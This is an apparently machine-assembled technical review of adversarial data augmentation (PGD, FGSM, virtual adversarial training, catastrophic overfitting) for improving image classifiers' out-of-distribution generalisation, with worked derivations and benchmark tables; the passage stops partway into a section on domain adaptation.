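# Adversarial data augmentation with bounded perturbations for out-of-distribution generalisation

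## Distribution shift and worst-case perturbations

Adversarial data augmentation trains a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training inputs. The training program chooses each alteration, within a set limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible. Researchers first used the method to protect image classifiers against tampering. Since 2018 some have also used it to improve out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which means accuracy on data that differ in kind from the training data, such as images of foggy streets for a model trained only on clear ones. Most of this work concerns images, as do the examples here.

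### Training on average loss

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each possible label. A 32×32 colour image, for example, is input as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The function depends on its weights, θ, which can number in the millions in a neural network. A loss L(θ, x, y) scores the prediction for input x with correct label y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. This loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

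Training lowers the loss using its gradient with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input, as *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explains. For the small colour image, this gives 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the picture, showing how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

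Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. ERM is the baseline in most of the tests to come. The developer really wants to minimise the true risk, the average loss over the whole distribution behind the examples, but nobody can compute it. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the standard justification for minimising the empirical risk instead. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows. This justification covers the source domain, meaning the distribution that supplied the training data, but not a target domain, a different distribution on which someone later tests or uses the model.

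### Corruptions, styles and spurious features

Most of the shifts that matter here are covariate shifts, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. The term covers changes that affect classifiers in very different ways.

Corruption is the simplest kind of shift, in which the scene stays the same but the image quality gets worse. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of synthetic damage, including noise, blur, fog, lower contrast and JPEG compression, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each kind is applied at five severities. The paper defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over such damage, and contrasts it with adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the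 worst small change tailored to the classifier. A model could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training sets scraped from the web already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for models trained on them. They built six stranger distortions, such as mosaics of unrelated pictures and images cut into bent vertical strips. Average accuracy on these was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied far more between models, though the best models matched or beat the best human observers in a laboratory test. A high ImageNet-C score for a web-trained model may therefore reflect exposure to similar corruptions during training. This problem mostly does not affect older experiments, whose models were trained only on clean photographs.

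A change of style is a larger shift. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the PACS benchmark, which has 9,991 images of seven categories (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A sketch of a giraffe keeps the animal's outline but loses its colour, texture and surroundings.

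Going from photographs to drawings is still hard for a model that has not seen drawings, though some large models handle drawings well. CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, recognises objects in sketches and paintings very well. However, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 7.9% of the web images it examined, about 16 million, were sketches, paintings or similar renditions. When CLIP was trained on 57 million natural images alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

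In the third sort of shift, a feature that predicted the label in training, called a spurious feature, no longer predicts it. The picture need not be damaged or restyled. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows are in green pastures and most camels are in deserts. The classifier can reach a low training loss by separating green landscapes from beige ones. A new photograph of a cow on a beach may be sharp, and the animal is still a cow, but the background no longer predicts the label.

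Models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on clues to where an image came from instead of the state of the lungs, according to work by DeGrave and colleagues cited in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020). *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a benchmark of spurious correlations for large models that answer questions about pictures. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved those models even on spurious patterns that the examples did not include, so training can at least partly reduce their reliance on such patterns.

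### The min-max objective

Adversarial training began with a different failure of ERM. An algorithm can change an image that a network classifies correctly so that the network gets it wrong, even though a person can barely see the difference. Stating this exactly requires a measure of the distance between two images, and two are common. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions.

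A norm ball of radius ε around an image contains every image within distance ε of it. Under ℓ∞ the ball is a box, since each value can move up or down by up to ε independently of the others. Under ℓ2 the radius limits the combined size of all the changes, so a perturbation can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

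min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the source domain and δ is the perturbation. Without the inner maximum, the formula is the risk that ERM tries to minimise. With the maximum, a low value means that hardly any training image has a neighbour inside its ball on which the model does badly. The formula does not directly constrain the model outside the balls.

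In practice, a training program alternates between finding a high-loss perturbation for each image in a batch under the current weights and updating the weights as if the perturbed images were the training data. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. These conditions don't hold in practice, because real networks are not differentiable everywhere and the program finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

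For the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Start at a random point inside the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights fixed.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that the loss rises.
4. Project the result back into the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball this means clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.
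5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the final image.

(One step of full size ε, without the random start or the repeats, is the older fast gradient sign method.)

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8 on the 0–255 scale (8/255 in the units used here) and seven steps of size 2. Four steps in one direction take a value from the centre of the box to its wall, so without the projection, seven steps could leave the box. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. In these 2017 results, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the source domain by about eight points, and each weight update needed eight gradient computations instead of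 one.

The evidence that PGD comes close to the true worst case is experimental. The loss has many local maxima inside each perturbation ball, and no proof rules out one much higher than those PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers.

### How small the ball is

Take the CIFAR-10 setting. The largest ℓ2 change that an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 permits is one in which all 3,072 values move by the full 8/255, and its length is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. (The figure depends on image size. At 224×224 pixels the same ℓ∞ radius permits an ℓ2 change of about 12.2.)

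Brightening every value by 0.1, a mild corruption, is an ℓ2 change of about 5.5, roughly three times the ball's radius of 1.74. If a photograph has values around 0.5 and a drawing of the same object is mostly white, with values near 1, the distance between them is roughly √3,072 × 0.5, or 27.7, which is sixteen times the radius. These pixel values are invented for illustration, but no realistic pair would have a distance close to 1.74.

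Enlarging the pixel ball until it includes the drawings will not work, because the radius needed to reach a typical drawing is about the radius at which labels become meaningless. Mądry and colleagues note that an adversary allowed to change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

The central question is why training on tiny perturbations should help with much larger changes. Images such as drawings lie far outside the region where training controls the loss, so any benefit must be indirect, through the features the model uses. One plausible explanation is that a network trained with ERM relies on many faint pixel patterns, that adversarial training makes those patterns useless, and that the coarser features that remain are somewhat more reliable in foggy images or pencil drawings.

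If that explanation is right, adversarial training should fail to stop a model from relying on coarse features such as the background. A green pasture is still green after every pixel value has moved by 3%, so training on such small perturbations does not penalise the model for using it.

### Expected, random and adversarial changes

Data augmentation is much older than these adversarial methods. Ordinarily, a developer adds shifted, cropped or mirrored copies of the training images because such variations will occur at test time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contrasts this with its own method, which uses inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues describe ordinary augmentation as replacing the inner maximum in the formula above with an average over random transformations.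 Adversarial augmentation requires only the current model and a radius, rather than a guess about the target domain, which is a large part of its appeal when the target is unknown.

Random noise inside the ball would also need no guess and takes far less computation, but it has very little effect. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of typical size m. A perturbation that moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. Random moves of +ε and −ε mostly cancel, and typically change the output by about εm√n. For 3,072 inputs, the first perturbation changes the output about 55 times as much as the random one, though both move each input by ε.

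Experiments support the same conclusion for deep networks, although these are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on fast gradient sign examples. The error rate on these examples was 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% and 90.4% after training with two kinds of random noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training. The comparison favours adversarial training because the test used the same kind of perturbation as that method.

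*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) provides a fairer comparison. Its method penalises the largest change in the model's output within a ball around each input, and needs no labels. On clean CIFAR-10 images, error was 6.67% for the baseline, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with adversarial ones. Random perturbations gave less than half of the improvement that adversarial ones did, and even that larger improvement was under one percentage point.

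Goodfellow and colleagues tested ordinary accuracy and resistance to perturbation. Miyato and colleagues tested both as well, and added tests with few labelled examples. Neither paper was about new domains. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) introduced that aim in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*. They study single-source domain generalisation, where a model is trained on one source domain, without target data of any kind, and then used on targets not specified in advance. Their example is a self-driving car's vision system that encounters weather and cities missing from its training set.

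Volpi and colleagues kept the min-max form but took the maximum over whole distributions near the source, explicitly aiming for resistance to changes larger than the imperceptible ones of earlier work. They measure distance between the features that the network computes in its last hidden layer, so adding colour to a greyscale image, a large change in pixels, can count as a small one. This directly addresses the limited size of earlier perturbations, but it assumes that features learned from one domain still measure similarity sensibly outside it, which only tests on other domains can check.

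## Training on fast gradient sign examples: Goodfellow et al. (2014)

Volpi and colleagues took the min-max form from research on the narrower problem of stopping tiny input changes from fooling a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues had discovered such changes, and researchers first guessed that extreme non-linearity and overfitting caused them to work. Shortly afterwards, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. They used that idea to derive a fast way to build adversarial examples and a practical way to train on them.

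### Why small changes add up

A photograph stored with 8 bits per value cannot record differences smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier ought to ignore changes of that size. A weighted sum of the inputs does not ignore them, because changes that follow the signs of the weights add up instead of cancelling. With weights of average size 0.1 and moves of 1/255, the output changes by 1.2 for a 32×32 colour image and by 59 for a 224×224 one, though no single value has moved any further. (Models with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so the real growth is slower.)

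Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore guessed that a perturbation designed for a linear model would damage deep networks too. They tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99.9% for a one-layer classifier and to 89.4% for a deep network of maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A change of 0.25 is large compared with 8/255, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.

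The linear account also helps to explain why different models often misclassify the same perturbed image in the same way. When the maxout network and a one-layer classifier both misclassified a perturbed image, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points and so behaves much less linearly. This is decent evidence that the models share a linear component, but it leaves many of the shared mistakes unexplained.

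### Deriving the sign step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. In an ℓ∞ ball each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. Each product is therefore at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has full size and the same sign as gᵢ. So the perturbation that most raises the approximate loss is

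δ = ε sign(g)

and the rise is ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation per image, where PGD needs one for every step. FGSM maximises the straight-line approximation exactly, but it finds the worst image in the ball only if the real loss is close to a straight line all the way across.

Under an ℓ2 bound, ε limits the length of δ as a whole. The product g·δ is then greatest when δ points along g, which gives δ = εg/‖g‖₂ and a rise of ε‖g‖₂. At the same ε, the sign step is about 55 times as long in straight-line distance for an image of 3,072 values. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained ImageNet networks on both kinds of step over the same range of ε. Training on ℓ2 steps gave only 22.5% accuracy on sign-step images at ε = 16/255, while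 the better sign-step methods gave over 70%, probably because the ℓ2 steps were so much shorter.

### Logistic regression and the ℓ1 penalty

For logistic regression the sign step really is the worst case. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, weights w and a constant b, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The gradient with respect to x points along −yw, so the sign step is −εy·sign(w). It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ whatever the image. No other perturbation in the ball lowers it more, and the loss depends only on the margin, so the worst-case loss is

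log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

(The formula printed by Goodfellow and colleagues multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y as well. That gives the right sign for y = 1, but for y = −1 it turns the penalty into a reward.)

With w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) and y = 1, the margin is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0 and the loss is 0.313. With ε = 0.1, the attack changes x to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Since ‖w‖₁ is 3.5, the margin falls by 0.35 to 0.65, and the loss rises to 0.420. The effect is much larger with hundreds of pixels instead of three inputs. A logistic regression model that classified 3s and 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

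The worst-case loss resembles the common ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. But in the adversarial loss, ‖w‖₁ is inside the exponential, where a large enough margin can cancel it. Multiplying the weights in the example by ten raises the margin to 10. The attack reduces it by 3.5 to 6.5, where the loss is about 0.0015. The attack now adds about 0.0015 to the loss, down from 0.107, whereas an ℓ1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 would have risen from 0.35 to 3.5.

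This cancellation requires a model that can reach large margins. A model that already underfits will underfit more under adversarial training. On MNIST, though, the ℓ1 penalty hindered training more than adversarial training did. The maxout network trained well on perturbations with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 coefficient of 0.0025 on its first layer kept its training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let it train but brought no benefit.

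Logistic regression also gives a precise version of the idea that adversarial training makes faint patterns useless. Input i contributes |wᵢ|(y·sign(wᵢ)·xᵢ − ε) to the reduced margin. If input i averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, a weight of the correct sign contributes |wᵢ|(μ − ε) on average, which is positive only if μ is larger than ε. At ε = 0.03, using a faint texture with μ = 0.01 therefore lowers the margin on average. A green background with μ = 0.3 keeps nine tenths of its average contribution, whether or not it still predicts the label in another domain.

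### The MNIST experiments

To train deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean and perturbed versions of each image:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε sign(g), y)

As in PGD training, each weight update treats the current perturbation as fixed. Here, the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient does not account for how the perturbation would change with the weights. Other perturbations, such as small rotations of the input, do let the gradient account for this change, but training on them regularised the network much less.

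Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on ordinary test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. The researchers then enlarged each layer from 240 to 1,600 units. Because error on clean validation images had levelled off while error on perturbed ones had not, they used the perturbed error to decide when to stop training. Error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had 1.14% error, so adversarial training prevented about 36 mistakes at that size. The 0.782% average was the best reported for models that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

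Error on FGSM images fell much further, to 17.9%. Images built to fool the ordinarily trained network caused a similar error in the new network, 19.6%, which suggests that the resistance was not just an artefact of the new network's own gradients. The resistance was still far from complete, and the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%.

Training on random noise barely helped on the same test, even though one of the two kinds of noise tested moved every pixel by exactly ε, as FGSM does. Kurakin and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNet. At ε = 2/255, accuracy on FGSM images was 40.7% after ordinary training, and 38.8% and 38.3% after training on two kinds of noise.

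None of these experiments used a shifted test domain, and even the gain in source accuracy did not carry over to larger problems. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues saw clean accuracy drop from 78.4% to 77.6% after one-step adversarial training. They suggest that it acts as a regulariser, which helps a model that overfits a small dataset but can hurt one that still makes many errors on its training images.

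### Perturbing hidden layers

Adversarial training can also perturb a network's hidden activations instead of the pixels. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the best results from perturbing hidden layers, but their networks used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when units had no upper limit, training made the activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. Perturbing the input usually worked better for these networks. With units that saturate, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input.

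Rotating the activations avoids the scaling problem, because the change a rotation makes grows with the activations. Networks trained successfully this way, but the regularising effect was much weaker than that of additive changes to the input. The best results with hidden perturbations never involved perturbing the final hidden layer. Only a linear layer and a softmax or sigmoid follow it, and these are too simple to learn to resist the perturbations, so the networks underfitted. Later methods that limit perturbations by distance between features could have the same scaling problem, because training also sets the scale of the features.

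### Label leaking

Training on FGSM images can fail even when the network classifies those images accurately. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with FGSM and found that the attack made images easier for it to classify. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 8/255.

They named this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the label. In logistic regression, for example, the perturbation is −ε·sign(w) for one class and +ε·sign(w) for the other. A linear model cannot exploit this pattern, because the perturbation always lowers its margin, but a deep network can learn to recognise it. Label leaking also occurred in the 2014 MNIST network, but at ε = 0.3 it affected only 79 of the 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to notice at the time.

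One remedy for label leaking is to compute the perturbation without the correct label, such as by stepping towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. With this change, accuracy on perturbed ImageNet images stayed near 73%, below the 77.3% on clean ones. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even without true labels, and treated it as a natural result of one-step training. Changing the label also didn't fix a more basic weakness, which is vulnerability to multi-step attacks. A network trained on these one-step perturbations had 73.9% accuracy under the same one-step attack at ε = 16/255, but 1.5% when the attack took many small steps.

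### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called a more sudden failure "catastrophic overfitting". On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their network trained with plain FGSM had 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting the step from a random point in the ball raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% but took more than five times as long.

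Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse over each epoch (one pass through the training data). Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point in its ball, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way. The average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. FGSM assumes that the loss is nearly linear across the ball, and after the collapse this was false. Linearity may explain why ordinary networks are easy to fool, but a collapsed network is extremely non-linear close to its training images.

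A random start helped mainly by shortening the average perturbation. FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well, with 45.35% accuracy under PGD against 45.60% with one, both with early stopping. Random starts raised the largest workable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero.

The collapse is easy to miss because the usual measurements improve. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD also rose, to 86%, so that attack did not reveal the collapse. A developer needs to run a longer PGD attack on held-out images throughout training, and Wong and colleagues showed that stopping at the first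 sharp drop preserves some of the robustness. Research on domain shift needs this check too, because a collapsed network has in effect gone back to training on clean images, and its failure on foggy photographs would be poor evidence against adversarial training.

### Remedies and recent results

Several explanations of the collapse involve leaked labels. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found that perturbations from a collapsed network contain label information that comes to dominate its predictions. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, showed that some of this information transfers, so a perturbation can push other images towards the same label. Their method, LIET, computes a pattern for each class on a plain grey image,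 then adds or subtracts it at random before the FGSM step. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, where a network learns to respond to a planted pattern and ignore the rest of the image.

Other remedies are meant to keep the one-step approximation accurate. GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises differences in gradient direction within the ball. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 tests, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM. N-FGSM starts from noise drawn from a range wider than ε. *SORA* (2026) also lists methods that adjust the step size during training.

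In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same network, data and training schedule. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 min |
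| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 min |

Plain FGSM avoids a score of zero because the benchmark keeps the weights with the best PGD accuracy on validation images, and these weights can come from before a collapse. LIET scores within about half a point of PGD and takes little more than a third of the time. The benchmark does not test any of the methods on a shifted domain.

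*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few inputs, and replaces the sign step with one derived from an ℓp norm, a family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Training with this step, a random start and a penalty on changes in the output reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same method with the sign step collapsed in one of three runs.

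Pan instead intervenes on the weights. Along the straight line from a running average of past weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69–77% of its value. Training therefore does almost nothing to move the network back towards the robust weights. Pan proposes resetting the network to the running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops more than eight points below its best. When this reset was added to a strong one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. Four runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%, and resetting did not fix plain FGSM training, where the average drifted along with the weights.

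Even when training avoids the collapse, raising ε to cover larger shifts lowers accuracy on the source domain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* that the loss of clean accuracy worsens as ε grows.

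## Virtual adversarial training: Miyato et al. (2018)

Unlike FGSM, Miyato et al.'s virtual adversarial training (VAT) penalises changes in the model's own output, so it also works on unlabelled images. Other researchers later used this property to train on images from a target domain, where images are often plentiful but labels are scarce.

### Comparing two outputs

VAT needs a measure of how far one set of label probabilities is from another, and Miyato and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over the same labels it is

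D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over the labels. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. If a perturbation moves a two-class prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25, or about 0.226. In the opposite direction it would be 0.311, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Write p(x) for the model's output at x. The VAT penalty at x is the largest divergence within an ℓ2 ball:

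LDS(x) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of D(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

LDS stands for local distributional smoothness. The name is confusing because a high value means the output is not smooth. (The first version of the method, from 2015, had a minus sign in front.) The full objective is the average loss L(θ, x, y) over the labelled inputs, plus a weight times the average LDS over all inputs, labelled or not. Miyato and colleagues set that weight to 1 in all their benchmark comparisons and tuned only ε.

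VAT differs from adversarial training even on labelled images. Suppose a model assigns a blurry picture of a cat a 60% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog. Adversarial training pushes the prediction for the perturbed copy towards 100% cat, while VAT pushes it towards the original 60% and 40% and relies on the ordinary loss to make the model more confident. VAT also needs some labels, because a model that gives every input the same output has a penalty of zero.

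### Finding the worst direction

FGSM follows the gradient at the clean image. Here that gradient is useless. The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and can't be negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum, and the gradient vanishes there. The first term of the Taylor expansion that carries any information is the second-order one:

D(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the perturbation δ, evaluated at δ = 0. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Among perturbations of length ε, the second-order term is largest when δ points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The term then equals ½ε²λ₁.

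For a 32×32 colour image H has about 9.4 million entries, and the time needed to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Power iteration is much cheaper. It starts from a random vector d of length 1, replaces d with Hd, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication by H scales the part of d along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part along the top eigenvector comes to dominate. (This fails only if d starts exactly perpendicular to it.)

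Power iteration uses H only in the product Hd, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along d. A finite difference approximates this rate by subtracting the gradient at zero perturbation from the gradient a tiny step along d, then dividing by the length of the step. The gradient at zero perturbation is zero, and power iteration rescales the result anyway, so neither the subtraction nor the division is needed. Each round therefore requires only one gradient computation, at a point slightly away from the image.

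With one round, the whole procedure for a batch of images is:

1. Compute the current output p(x) for each image and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
3. Move the image by 10⁻⁶ along d, and compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the perturbation at that point.
4. Rescale this gradient to length ε. The result is the virtual adversarial perturbation.
5. Compute the divergence between p(x) and the output at the perturbed image, and update the weights to lower it together with the ordinary loss. As in FGSM training, this update treats the perturbation as fixed.

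The algorithm in Miyato et al. (2018) omits ε from its fourth step and so returns a perturbation of length 1, although the paper's formula for the perturbation includes ε. The earlier algorithm for the same computation, in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda et al., 2015), does multiply by ε. A programmer who copied the 2018 version literally would train with a radius of 1, whatever value of ε they had chosen.

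If H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the random start is d = (0.6, 0.8), a single round gives Hd = (2.4, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.949, 0.316). The penalty in that direction is ½ε²(4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 1.85ε², compared with 2ε² in the best direction, (1, 0), and an average of 1.25ε² over random directions. A second round would raise the penalty to 1.99ε².

Random directions do far worse with real images. Ten class probabilities that sum to 1 can vary in only nine independent ways, so H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, however many pixels there are. If the second-order approximation holds, the average penalty over random directions with 3,072 inputs is at most 9/3,072 of the maximum, or about 0.3%. Having so few non-zero eigenvalues also helps explain why one round is usually enough, since the first multiplication by H removes the vector's components in the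 remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,063. On CIFAR-10 with few labels, test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues warn that other data and models might need more rounds.

### Results with and without labels

The table gives test error for several kinds of training. "Random" means the VAT penalty with a random perturbation in place of the worst one. The last two columns are for semi-supervised training, where the model learned from both labelled and unlabelled images. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

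| Training | MNIST, all labels | CIFAR-10, all labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 1.11% | 6.67% | – | – |
| Random | 0.84% | 6.30% | 18.56% | 8.41% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 0.79% | – | – | – |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 0.71% | – | – | – |
| VAT | 0.64% | 5.81% | 14.87% | 6.83% |

On MNIST, VAT removed 47 of the baseline's 111 mistakes per 10,000 images, and random perturbations removed 27. The search covered radii up to 50 for random perturbations but only up to 5 for VAT, so the random method could take longer steps to compensate for its poor directions. VAT made only seven fewer mistakes than ℓ2 adversarial training, so the two methods perform similarly with full labels.

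VAT's advantage over random perturbations is larger when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was 3.7 percentage points with 4,000 labels and half a point when every image was labelled. On MNIST with 100 labelled digits, error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with VAT.

Miyato and colleagues tested whether VAT outperforms random perturbations only because random perturbations make the weight updates noisier. On MNIST, they averaged nine random perturbations per update, which reduced the noise to VAT's level early in training, and chose the best penalty weight for the random method. The random method still did worse than VAT, so the choice of perturbation direction matters in itself.

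Miyato et al. also showed how unlabelled data help, using eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points on a plane. Early in training, the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, ran through clusters of points, and the penalty was highest for the points next to it. Training lowered the penalty by pushing the boundary out of the clusters, so the unlabelled points in each cluster got the same prediction as the labelled points among them.

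The 2015 paper derives a formula for logistic regression that shows the same effect. The penalty is roughly ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖₂², where p is the predicted probability of one class and w the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 at 99% confidence, so an input on the boundary adds about 25 times as much to the penalty as a confidently classified one.

The best perturbation radius, ε, was surprisingly large. On CIFAR-10, it produced images that the researchers described as "on the verge of total corruption". The model did worse with a larger ε because training then smoothed its output across unrecognisable images. Too large an ε also hurts ordinary adversarial training.

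All of these test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the results are evidence only of efficient label use.

### Smoothing around target images

Unsupervised domain adaptation is an easier problem than single-source domain generalisation because the developer has unlabelled target images as well as labelled source images. If the source images are photographs and the target images are drawings, for example, training can put a small ball around each drawing instead of relying on the balls around photographs.

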